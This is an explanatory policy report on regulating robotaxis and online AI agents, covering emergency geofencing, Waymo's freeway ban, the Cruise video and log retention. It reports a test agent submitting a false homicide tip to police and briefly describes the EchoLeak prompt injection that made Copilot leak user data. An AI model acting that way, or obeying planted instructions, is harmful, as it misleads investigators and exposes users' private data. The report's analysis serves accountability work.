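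An official has to send a separate message to each manufacturer. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, six companies have received permits to test without a driver. If an official had to contact all six and needed 30 seconds for each, the last message would go out after three minutes, and that company might not issue its direction until five minutes after the official began. A shared system that sent one message to every company would remove most of that delay.

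**Heavy trucks.** Section 38751 exempts driverless trucks of 10,001 pounds or more from some of its requirements, but not from those on geofencing messages. The DMV's deployment rule repeats the geofencing duty only for lighter vehicles, which may leave truck companies unsure whether it applies to them. Trucks are also harder to divert because they can only use roads that are legal for their size and weight. If a detour conflicts with those limits, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while someone assesses the route, so a truck directed to leave the zone may have to stop inside it.

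**Agencies that never enrol.** Fire departments in big cities probably have the most to gain from enrolling, because many robotaxis operate there. A small department outside the service area has less reason to enrol until that area expands or driverless trucks begin using nearby motorways. A county dispatch centre could enrol on behalf of the departments it serves, since dispatchers can also send messages.

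### Use so far, and other places

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much agencies use the power, because section 38751 does not require agencies or companies to publish their messages. ABC7's account of how San Francisco's firefighters deal with Waymos did not mention geofencing, but this is weak evidence of low use, because the account appeared ten days after the power took effect and enrolment can take six weeks. SB 1246 should help from July 2028, when companies will have to give the DMV quarterly data on their responses to emergencies and to officials' requests, and the DMV will have to publish summary statistics. Counting geofencing messages separately and recording when the last car left each zone would show whether the messages work.

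Texas tightened its rules after similar incidents (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026), but the response plans it requires do not oblige a company to redirect a fleet by a deadline. Germany and Japan rely on a named supervisor who can intervene with individual vehicles, so their rules also do not provide a way to clear an area.

In July 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first* (2026)). It would create standard procedures for companies whose vehicles encounter crews at fires, crashes and road closures, according to Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*. A federal law would be a good place to require a single message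 format, because the same few companies operate in many states and would otherwise have to build a different system for each.

In December 2026, firefighters in Portland, Oregon, wanted the City Council to address their concerns about Waymo before the company launched there (Z100 Portland, *Firefighter Concerns Over Waymo*, 2026). Portland could ask Waymo to accept its dispatchers' geofencing messages from the first day of service, since the company already has to handle such messages in California.

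## Ordering a fleet off the road

A geofencing message clears a few streets for an hour or two, but a regulator has to restrain the whole fleet to deal with a fault in the cars' shared software. US law offers two main ways to do this. A state can restrict or withdraw the company's permit, and a federal recall can require the company to fix its software. In 2026 Waymo went through both because its cars kept driving into freeway roadworks.

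### California's graded measures

Sections 228.22 to 228.26 of the California DMV's deployment rules let the department choose a measure that fits the problem. It can reduce the number of cars in an area or the hours they operate, exclude a district or a type of road, or require a test driver or support worker in each car. If none of that is enough, it can suspend or revoke the permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023.

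Excluding a type of road is fairly easy. To get a permit, a manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the conditions they were designed for. The software therefore already has limits, and an order to avoid freeways tightens one of them. The company can make the change centrally and send it to every car.

The department normally gives 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a permit. Its grounds include misleading information, a failure to answer its questions, and an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. A company that wants a hearing before the order takes effect has ten days to ask for one. If the department has not ruled by the effective date, it must postpone the order until it does.

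The department can skip the notice if the cars pose an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented safety information, or if the cars are under an open federal recall of their driving system. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime.

The hearing officer is the department's director or an employee the director appoints, so the first person to review the order works for the agency that issued it. An outside hearing officer would be fairer for an order that can idle a large business overnight, and the review need not take any longer.

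### Thirteen cars in closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars started driving into construction zones. The company's recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, describes one case in Phoenix on 11 April 2026 and five more there on 19 April. In each, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned closure.

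Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the cases on 20 April and restricted freeway driving while engineers worked on the problem. Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that the restriction covered Phoenix. On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. According to the notice, the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

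The committee met the next day, and Waymo stopped freeway service in all its markets. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes the company's statement to TechCrunch that it had acted "voluntarily" and had notified state and federal regulators. The DMV has since referred to "prior restrictions" after the May incidents, so the state may have contributed to the decision.

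In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, every car running its fifth-generation driving system. The cars returned to freeways at the end of July, starting in Phoenix, with software that Waymo said had better "scene recognition" and routing around roadworks (Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*). They had been off the freeways for about ten weeks.

### The November order

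The new software did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass the Highway Patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. The dates are from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars enter planned closures in Phoenix |
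| 18 May | Seven cars enter active roadworks in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo stops freeway service |
| June | Waymo recalls 3,871 vehicles |
| Late July | Freeway service resumes, Phoenix first |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on Highway 101 |
| 6 November | One car tries to pass a traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | DMV bars driverless Waymos from California freeways |
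| 17 November | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a nationwide pause |

The DMV imposed the order on 11 November, though much of the coverage appeared on 17 November. By Potter's dates, the department acted five days after the last incident. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* places both incidents in the week of the order, which would make the gap three days at most.

How quickly Waymo complied is harder to establish. TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* cites a company spokesman as saying that Waymo left freeways across the country "that same day", but doesn't make clear whether he meant the 11th or the 17th. Potter says the national pause came days after the DMV's finding. If Potter is right, Waymos may have carried passengers on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin for most of a week after California judged the company's freeway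 driving an imminent hazard.

The DMV could not have prevented that, because its authority ends at the state line. It could have published the order on the day it took effect, which would have alerted regulators and passengers elsewhere. Its rules require a company under restriction to notify the owners of affected vehicles, but a robotaxi company usually owns its own cars, so hardly anyone else is notified.

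The order covers Waymo's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. Its taxis can still use surface streets. They make more than half a million trips a week on those streets across all its markets, according to the company's statement in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Paoletto reported that Waymo also plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

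If Waymo received the order on 11 November, it had until 16 November to request a hearing, which could have taken place as late as 7 December. Publicly, Waymo talked about working with the DMV rather than contesting the order. Cooperating is probably the quicker way to end the pause, although the rules set no deadline for the DMV to assess a company's evidence. The pause was still in place on 20 November, when Anderson (2026) reported on it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*, and the DMV had given no date for ending it.

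### School buses in Austin

In an earlier case, the people who saw the danger had no power over the permit. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. By 20 November 2025, the Austin Independent School District had counted 19 times that school year when a Waymo illegally passed one of its buses. Five were that month, after Waymo told the district it had updated the software.

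The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could show that they would obey the law. Waymo declined. California's rules provide for limits on hours, but a school district had no power to impose them, and the Texas authorisation scheme was not yet enforceable. The scheme is now enforceable, but its threshold of serious bodily injury might prevent the state from acting on a long series of near misses.

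NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles. The recall put on record a software fix that all of them had already received by 17 November.

By mid-January the district had recorded at least four more violations. That is a slower rate than in the autumn, though the winter holiday accounts for some of the drop. The update may well have helped, but it did not make the cars reliable at a basic driving task.

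### Recall or permit?

Under federal law, a manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. NHTSA can also order a recall, but if the company resists, the agency may have to prove the defect in court. Most companies recall voluntarily, and Waymo did so in both cases.

| | Federal recall | California permit restriction |
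|---|---|---|
| Speed in the freeway case | About a month after the Bay Area incidents | Five days after the last incident |
| Scope | Cars with the defective system, in every state | All the company's driverless cars on California freeways, whatever their software |
| Proof | A safety-related defect, which the company usually concedes | The DMV's own finding of an imminent hazard, with a hearing afterwards |
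| Driving in the meantime | Usually still lawful | Forbidden at once |
| Return to normal | When the company installs its repair | When the DMV accepts the company's evidence |

The five-day figure makes the DMV look somewhat faster than it was. The fault it was responding to had been public since May, and the order came nearly six months after the Bay Area incidents.

Many owners never took their recalled cars in for repair. A company that owns its whole fleet and can update it remotely doesn't have this problem, so robotaxi recalls have become almost routine. Parks counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, after recalls involving flooded roads, school buses, towed vehicles, and low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles.

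The more serious weakness is that a company can complete a recall without showing an outside body that the repair works. In both of Waymo's cases, the cars repeated the behaviour after the company updated them. The DMV's order addresses this by barring Waymo from resuming driverless freeway service in California until the department has reviewed its next repair.

The permit restriction is also broader than the June recall, which did not cover Waymo's newer vans with the sixth-generation system. The DMV's statement did not identify the system in the three cars on Highway 101. Either they were older cars and the June repair failed, or they were newer vans and the recall missed a fault that both generations share. The restriction covers both possibilities, so the DMV did not have to work out the cause before acting.

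The two tools can also work together. A manufacturer must send the DMV a copy of its defect report the day it files it with NHTSA, and the DMV may then immediately suspend the recalled cars. Suspending them in June would have achieved little, because Waymo had already left the freeways and a full suspension would also have halted its city service. The power would be more useful against a company that filed a recall and kept driving as before.

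### Too blunt?

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Potter repeats these figures. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts that record with the DMV's finding of an imminent hazard. The DMV acted after incidents in which nobody was hurt. If Waymo's figures hold on freeways, a ban could make the roads more dangerous by sending some passengers back to human drivers.

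This argument would be strong against suspending Waymo's whole service, but it is weaker against a freeway restriction. The company's figures cover all its driverless miles, and for most of its history it has concentrated on surface streets. When the DMV acted, the public freeway service had run for only about ten months, excluding the summer pause.

Mistakes can also do more harm at higher speeds. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by TechSpot, said that freeways are in principle simpler than city streets because they have no pedestrians or cross traffic, but that they leave much less margin for error. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25.

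The lack of injuries is weaker evidence than it sounds. The recall notice and the DMV's statement describe 16 cars entering freeway construction zones. If each entry had a probability *p* of injuring someone, the chance of 16 entries without an injury would be:

(1 − *p*)^16

If each entry had a 17% chance of causing an injury, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing sixteen harmless entries in a row. The record is therefore compatible with a risk as high as one injury in every six entries. The evidence may be even weaker, because several cars entered on the same day and probably met similar conditions.

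An average over millions of miles can also hide a danger to a few people. Waymo's good record at city junctions does little for a road worker standing behind a line of cones. The DMV was right to base its finding on closures where workers and equipment were present.

The department had narrower options. It could have barred Waymo only from stretches of freeway with scheduled roadworks, which road agencies usually know about in advance. That might have prevented the Phoenix incidents, but not the one on Interstate 280, which involved a police traffic break. It could also have allowed passenger service with a test driver in each car, which would have protected road workers while letting Waymo gather evidence. Unless there was a practical obstacle, this would have been a better first step than ending the service.

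### Too late?

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, told reporters that California had been firmer than regulators usually are with this industry. But the order came after Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes on at least four days in seven months.

A regulator that stopped a fleet after every first mistake would rarely let it drive, and would learn little about which mistakes were likely to recur. But the pattern was clear by late May, because Waymo had restricted freeway driving in April and within a month its cars in another state had entered roadworks. The DMV's best time to intervene was probably July, when the cars were already off the freeways and Waymo wanted to return them. Asking then for proof that the repair worked would have meant a few more weeks of slower trips for passengers. The department might still have approved a repair that later failed, but it could have required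 trials at real lane closures with a specialist in the car.

No regulator can respond as fast as incidents unfold. Seven cars entered roadworks on 18 May, and Waymo's committee met the next day, too late to help the crews working that night. Waymo could set its system to close a stretch of freeway to the whole fleet as soon as one car drives between cones there. The car would have to detect its mistake, or a remote operator would have to spot it, and a false alarm would send some passengers on a detour. The DMV's list of possible restrictions is open-ended, so the DMV could make such a system a condition of Waymo's return.

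## Obtaining an agent's records

Before a regulator can decide whether a driverless fleet is safe to return to the road, it has to find out what the cars did. After an ordinary crash, a police officer can ask the driver what happened, and a court can later question the driver under oath, but neither can question a driverless car. A software agent built on a chatbot will answer if asked why it bought something, but it generates that answer on the spot and may have no record of the purchase to draw on. Investigators therefore rely on logs instead of testimony, and the company under investigation usually controls those logs.

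### Ways to demand a record

A party to a lawsuit can subpoena records from anyone who has them, including companies outside the case. US police can also subpoena basic account details, such as a customer's name and means of payment, but they generally need a warrant to read private messages. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* notes that courts have yet to work out how the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches, applies to robotaxi video.

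Subpoenas and warrants take time, and neither helps if the company has already deleted the record. A preservation demand requires the company to keep the record but not yet hand it over. Under the federal Stored Communications Act, police can make a communications provider keep existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, without asking a judge. The Act may not cover a taxi's cabin camera, though police can still ask the company to keep the footage.

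In civil cases, a party must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a judge can issue a preservation order to make the duty specific. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can try to repair the harm if a party carelessly loses electronic evidence, but it can tell the jury to presume the evidence was unfavorable to that party only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. A company outside the lawsuit usually has no duty to keep evidence until it receives a subpoena. This is a problem with online agents because the company that ran the model may not be a party to the lawsuit.

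A regulator's request needs neither a judge nor a lawsuit. Companies answer it mainly because the regulator can take away their permit.

### What California makes robotaxi companies keep

One company usually holds almost all the records that matter for a robotaxi, including the sensor data, the video, the software version and the remote operators' sessions. The California DMV requires each car to have a separate recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in a read-only format. The company must keep the data for three years. The legislature set these minimums in 2012, long before anyone ran a commercial robotaxi.

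The company must also send the DMV the full crash report it files with NHTSA, by the federal deadline. If the federal government drops its reporting order, California will keep applying the June 2025 version. Early in 2026, The Frisc reported that the federal database was more thorough than California's and that there was no guarantee it would survive, and the new rule addresses both problems.

A company has no duty to save sensor data when its car blocks a fire engine without touching it, but the car should appear in the company's quarterly report on immobilised vehicles. The report gives the time, coordinates and identification number for each robotaxi, and is due on the last day of March, June, September and December. The DMV could therefore get the details of a citywide failure within 11 days if it happened on 20 December, but might wait almost three months if it happened on 2 January.

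If the DMV wants the data sooner, it has to request it. It can send the preliminary information notice, which can follow a police officer's notice of noncompliance, or a Request for Information, which can cover the car's encounters with emergency crews. The company has a "reasonable time" to answer either one, but only the preliminary notice can set a shorter deadline if there may be an imminent hazard.

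The DMV can act against the permit of a company that fails to answer the notice, but the rule that allows this uses the wrong name for the notice, "Preliminary Information Request". A court would probably overlook the error, but the DMV should correct it before a company's lawyers exploit it.

Federal regulators can ask for more data than California requires a vehicle's recorder to store. In 2026, NHTSA asked Waymo for all video from 30 seconds before contact until the end of the crash event, along with counts of lawsuits and of citations from police and school districts. The end of the event can matter more than the beginning, as it did for Cruise.

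### The Cruise video

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi then began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

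Cruise met officials from the DMV and the Highway Patrol the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the taxi had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and asked for the rest of the video, which it received on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service with immediate effect, finding that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide.

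Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm it hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to show all of it but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted the officials' view. Staff did not describe the dragging aloud, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them.

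Prosecutors took a harsher view of what Cruise had told NHTSA in writing, because its crash report also left out the dragging. The penalties came slowly:

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, and closer federal oversight |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation |

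The fines totaled about $2.1 million. General Motors, which owned Cruise, had spent more than $10 billion on the business and stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The suspension and the loss of trust did far more damage than the fines, so a company that understands this case has a strong reason to disclose everything at the first meeting.

The DMV also made mistakes. It relied on a video call when it should have asked for a copy of the file, and it let Cruise's cars carry passengers for 11 days after it had the full video. The current rules give the department better tools, but the recorder they require only has to store what happens before a collision, and the dragging happened afterwards. California should require companies to send the department, within a day, the unedited video of any crash that injures someone, from 30 seconds before the impact until the car is immobilised.

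### When police ask for robotaxi video

No public count exists of police requests for robotaxi footage. Google, which has the same parent company as Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of them. But that total covers all of Google's platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026), and Waymo's share is probably very small.

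Police files from Arizona show how some individual requests turned out. Of 88 Waymo crashes reported to police in the Phoenix area between September 2020 and December 2024, 43 were hit-and-runs, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026). In several of the hit-and-runs, officers asked for video and never received it. After a 2023 crash in Chandler, a passenger gave police a photograph of the fleeing car's number plate. Officers still asked Waymo repeatedly for its video, and the case eventually went inactive.

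Waymo says it generally requires a warrant or court order. A former prosecutor and a researcher who studies autonomous vehicles both suspect that Waymo is protecting itself. The researcher thinks the footage might show its cars braking for obstacles that do not exist. Neither offered evidence, and a simpler explanation is that the officers asked informally and Waymo's policy is to refuse informal requests. That policy makes sense for video of passengers, but it is harder to defend when someone has hit a Waymo car and the police want only a picture of the vehicle that drove away.

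When police do get footage, it can help them look for a suspect. Los Angeles police obtained Waymo's video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and posted it on YouTube to ask for help finding the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*.

A warrant can also arrive too late. In January 2026 a burglar took a Waymo to a San Francisco yoga studio and left in the same car, which had waited outside. Police filed a search warrant in April. By then Waymo no longer had the interior video and had blurred the faces in the exterior video, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in Slashdot's *A San Francisco Burglar Escaped in a Robotaxi*. The account details did not lead to the burglar either. Waymo does not disclose how long it keeps footage. The studio's camera had filmed the car, so the police could probably have asked Waymo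 within days to preserve the video.

Sometimes Waymo contacts the police first. In July 2026 it disabled a car in San Mateo and reported two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it. The police had a report of a real firearm, so a quick call was reasonable. But passengers cannot count on the warrant policy to keep what happens in the car from the police.

### Reconstructing what an online agent did

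The records of an online agent are usually spread among several companies. The deployer has the customer's account and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools. The developer has the model and may keep a copy of all its inputs and outputs. A tool provider, such as the ticket site or the bank, has its own record of the agent's requests. The user may have only the original instruction and a receipt.

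*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need from these companies, chiefly an activity log of every input and output for the model and each piece of scaffolding. Each entry needs a time, a session identifier and the component's version, so that investigators can put records from different companies in order.

Suppose the shopper's agent should have bought four tickets but bought forty. Several explanations are possible, and a different person would be answerable under each.

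| Possible explanation | Record that would show it | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper asked for forty | The shopper's instruction | The shopper and the deployer |
| A web page contained a planted instruction | The page's text as the model received it | The deployer or the developer |
| The ticket site returned errors, and the agent kept trying | The site's responses and the contents of the shopping cart | The ticket site |
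| The model misread the limit | The model's output and its reasoning trace | The developer, and perhaps the deployer |
| An update introduced a fault | The version number and a log of changes | Whoever made the update |

The ticket site's records alone would prove that somebody's software bought forty tickets, but not whether the shopper asked for them or someone hijacked the agent. To find out, investigators need the text that the model received just before it acted.

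A reasoning trace is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Ezell and colleagues caution that the trace does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators should use it to find leads, then check them against the inputs and the tool records.

They can also try to run the agent again, which requires the same model version, the same randomness settings and the same tools in the same state. Restoring the tools to that state is often impossible, for example because a concert has sold out or a web page has changed.

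Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a user's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak. Without the logs, Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for the user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults would probably need different repairs.

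General incident databases rarely capture how an agent's failure happened, so Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those 336 (24%) involved real harm. This percentage doesn't measure how often agents cause harm, because many of the other records came from researchers demonstrating a weakness. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes one attempt to explain failures by having language models infer possible causes from written incident reports, but nobody can confirm which cause is right without the logs.

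### Records that disappear

An online agent often runs as an instance, a temporary copy that starts for one task and stops when the task ends. It may work on a virtual computer with its own browser and files, and it may start further copies to do parts of the job. When the task ends, the hosting system typically deletes the virtual computer, including its browsing history, downloads and error messages, so the deployer has only what it chose to copy out.

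The model company may hold a second copy for a short time. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which they normally stored nothing.

A log kept for 30 days can be deleted before a plaintiff learns which company holds it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ticket seller notices the purchase after a week and sues an unknown defendant. Two weeks later a judge allows a subpoena to the bank, which takes two weeks to name the shopper, on day 35. The shopper identifies the shopping service, which takes two weeks to name the company whose model it uses. The seller's subpoena reaches that company on day 49, 19 days after it deleted the log. A preservation letter sent on day 7 would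 have arrived in time, but the seller did not yet know where to send it.

Even the company that holds an agent's log may be unable to find it. Uber's *Guidelines for Law Enforcement* ask police for details such as a phone number, a number plate or a trip's time and place, because a name may match many accounts. A seller may have no comparable identifier for an agent, and linking a log to a person is a separate problem.

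### Chatbot logs in court

The largest preservation order of this kind came from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023. Other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's conversations as evidence that it reproduced their articles, and argued that people who used it to get around paywalls might delete their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those from chats that users had deleted.

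OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, and it objected that the order to keep them made it break its promises to users. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June 2025. It did not cover business customers with zero-retention agreements, whose data OpenAI never stored. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended by agreement between the parties on 26 September, after 136 days.

The publishers then sought the contents. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. Almost none of the people who wrote those conversations had anything to do with the lawsuit. Removing names gives them some protection, but people often describe their families, jobs and illnesses in enough detail for someone who knows them to recognise them.

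Police demands have been much narrower. The first publicly known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data came to light in October 2025, in a child abuse investigation. The suspect had told an undercover agent about some of his prompts, and investigators asked OpenAI for the account used to send them. OpenAI reported 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. Those figures predate most people's use of agents that can buy things, so they are a poor guide to current demand.

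### How fast must a company answer?

The EU now has the clearest deadlines for handing over records. Since 18 August 2026, its e-Evidence Regulation has let judicial authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to hand over data for a criminal case. The provider has 10 days to comply, or 8 hours if there is an imminent threat to someone's life or safety or to critical infrastructure. The authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days, and can extend this by 30. A provider that ignores an order can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

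The Regulation covers communication services, and other online services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A chatbot that saves its users' conversations probably qualifies, but an agent service that stores nothing might not. An order covers only data the provider still has when the order arrives, so even the eight-hour deadline does not help if the log is already gone. The Regulation applies only to criminal cases, so the ticket seller could not use it.

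The American deadlines for AI developers are for reporting incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit.

| Rule | Deadline | What the company supplies |
|---|---|---|
| EU production order | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | The data themselves |
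| US civil subpoena | The date in the subpoena, with up to 14 days to object | The documents or data |
| California DMV requests to robotaxi companies | A "reasonable time" | Data and video about the incident |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | A short description of the incident |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | 72 hours | A report of the incident |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophic risks, so an agent that buys too many tickets would not trigger either of them. After a serious incident, a 72-hour report can still be valuable, because officials can learn from it whom to ask for the logs before the logs are deleted. By the time officials receive a 15-day report, up to half of a 30-day retention period has passed. Both laws would be more useful if they automatically required the developer to keep the logs after a reportable incident.

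### How much should companies keep?

The argument for keeping more records is that the people an agent harms have no say in how long its logs last. The ticket seller, for example, did not agree to the 30-day limit. Deleting logs quickly also makes a company harder to sue, whether or not that was its reason for deleting them.

However, an agent's log can contain passwords, medical questions and emails from people who have never used the agent. A hacker can steal anything a company stores, and a court can order the company to produce it, as happened with ChatGPT users' conversations. If every company kept its logs for 90 days instead of 30, the ticket seller would have been in time, but about three times as much private material would be at risk at any time.

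Waymo records video inside its robotaxis during trips, but records audio only during support calls or when the passenger turns on the microphones. Bruce Schneier, a security expert interviewed by Michigan Public, compared the cameras to a taxi driver watching the back seat in the mirror. Both allow supervision, but a mirror keeps no recording. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies privacy at MIT, doubts that companies need to monitor passengers at all, because they could install technology that protects privacy.

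California's mild privacy rule requires a company to either anonymize personal information that its car does not need for safe operation or tell passengers in writing what it collects and how it will use it. The rule does not require notice to people on the pavement. In the UK, people whom Waymo's external cameras may have filmed can ask the company to erase the data or send them about 30 seconds of blurred video. The right to erasure is valuable, but a hit-and-run driver could try to use it too, so a company should check for pending police requests before deleting anything.

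Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs for longer when an agent has access to purchasing accounts or helps with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. This is better than one long retention period for all logs, but the rule could be narrower. For each purchase, the deployer could keep the amount, the time, the software version and the text the model received just before it paid, and delete the rest of the conversation on the normal schedule. That text can also be private, but it is a small part of the log and the part most likely to show who gave the instruction.

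Faster preservation would also reduce the need for long retention. The seller in the example could not write to the model company on day 7, but it had the network address the order came from. If the law required each company to pass a preservation request to the next in the chain, the seller would need to reach only the hosting company. The hosting company knows that its customer is the shopping service, and the shopping service knows whose model it uses. A mistaken or malicious request would make the companies store one session's data for a few extra weeks, and nobody could read the data without a subpoena or a warrant.

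## Identifying an online agent and the person behind it

An officer who sees a driverless taxi run a red light can read its number plate and look up the company behind it. A website gets much less information when an agent visits. It usually logs the network address the request came from and a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the visitor's browser or other software. Anyone can put any name in that line. An agent that works through an ordinary copy of Chrome will often look like a person using Chrome.

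### A false tip in Philadelphia

At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police tip form. It claimed to remember someone near the scene "matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer. The model was running in an automated test that had it make up tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

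Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The tip had gone unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

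The tip did little harm, because it went to spam and never reached an investigator. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic contacted them. Nothing in the message showed that software had written it or whose software it was, so a detective who took it seriously would have been looking for a witness who did not exist.

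The police learned the truth only because Anthropic had kept its logs, searched them and decided to report what it found. A careless deployer might never have searched its logs, and a dishonest one would not have reported the findings. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases involving federal, state and local government websites, and the company notified each agency.

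### What agents disclose

Most agents on the market do little to help websites identify them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is an AI. Only seven had published the stable User-Agent strings and network addresses that a website needs to recognise them. Another six used Chrome-like strings and home or local network addresses, so their traffic resembled a person's. The maker of one agent, Browser Use, advertised that it could browse "like a human".

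The Index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not tests of how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. Developers did little to fill the gaps, giving substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries when asked for corrections.

Some companies argue that an agent shouldn't have to identify itself separately from its user. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser agent, says an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant". The comparison has some force for reading a page, since a shop doesn't ask whether a customer or her secretary is looking at its catalogue. It is weaker for purchases, because a secretary who orders too much can be questioned and can stop when told to. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself.

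Under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This clearly covers an agent that telephones a restaurant. But a provider could argue that the duty does not apply to an agent that fills in a web form, because the agent deals with a server and a human may read the result only days later, or never. A European version of the Philadelphia tip would be a good test of that argument.

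Even where Article 50(1) applies, a person may learn only that she is dealing with an AI. The provision does not require the provider to tell her which system it is, who deployed it or whom it is acting for.

### An ID for each running copy

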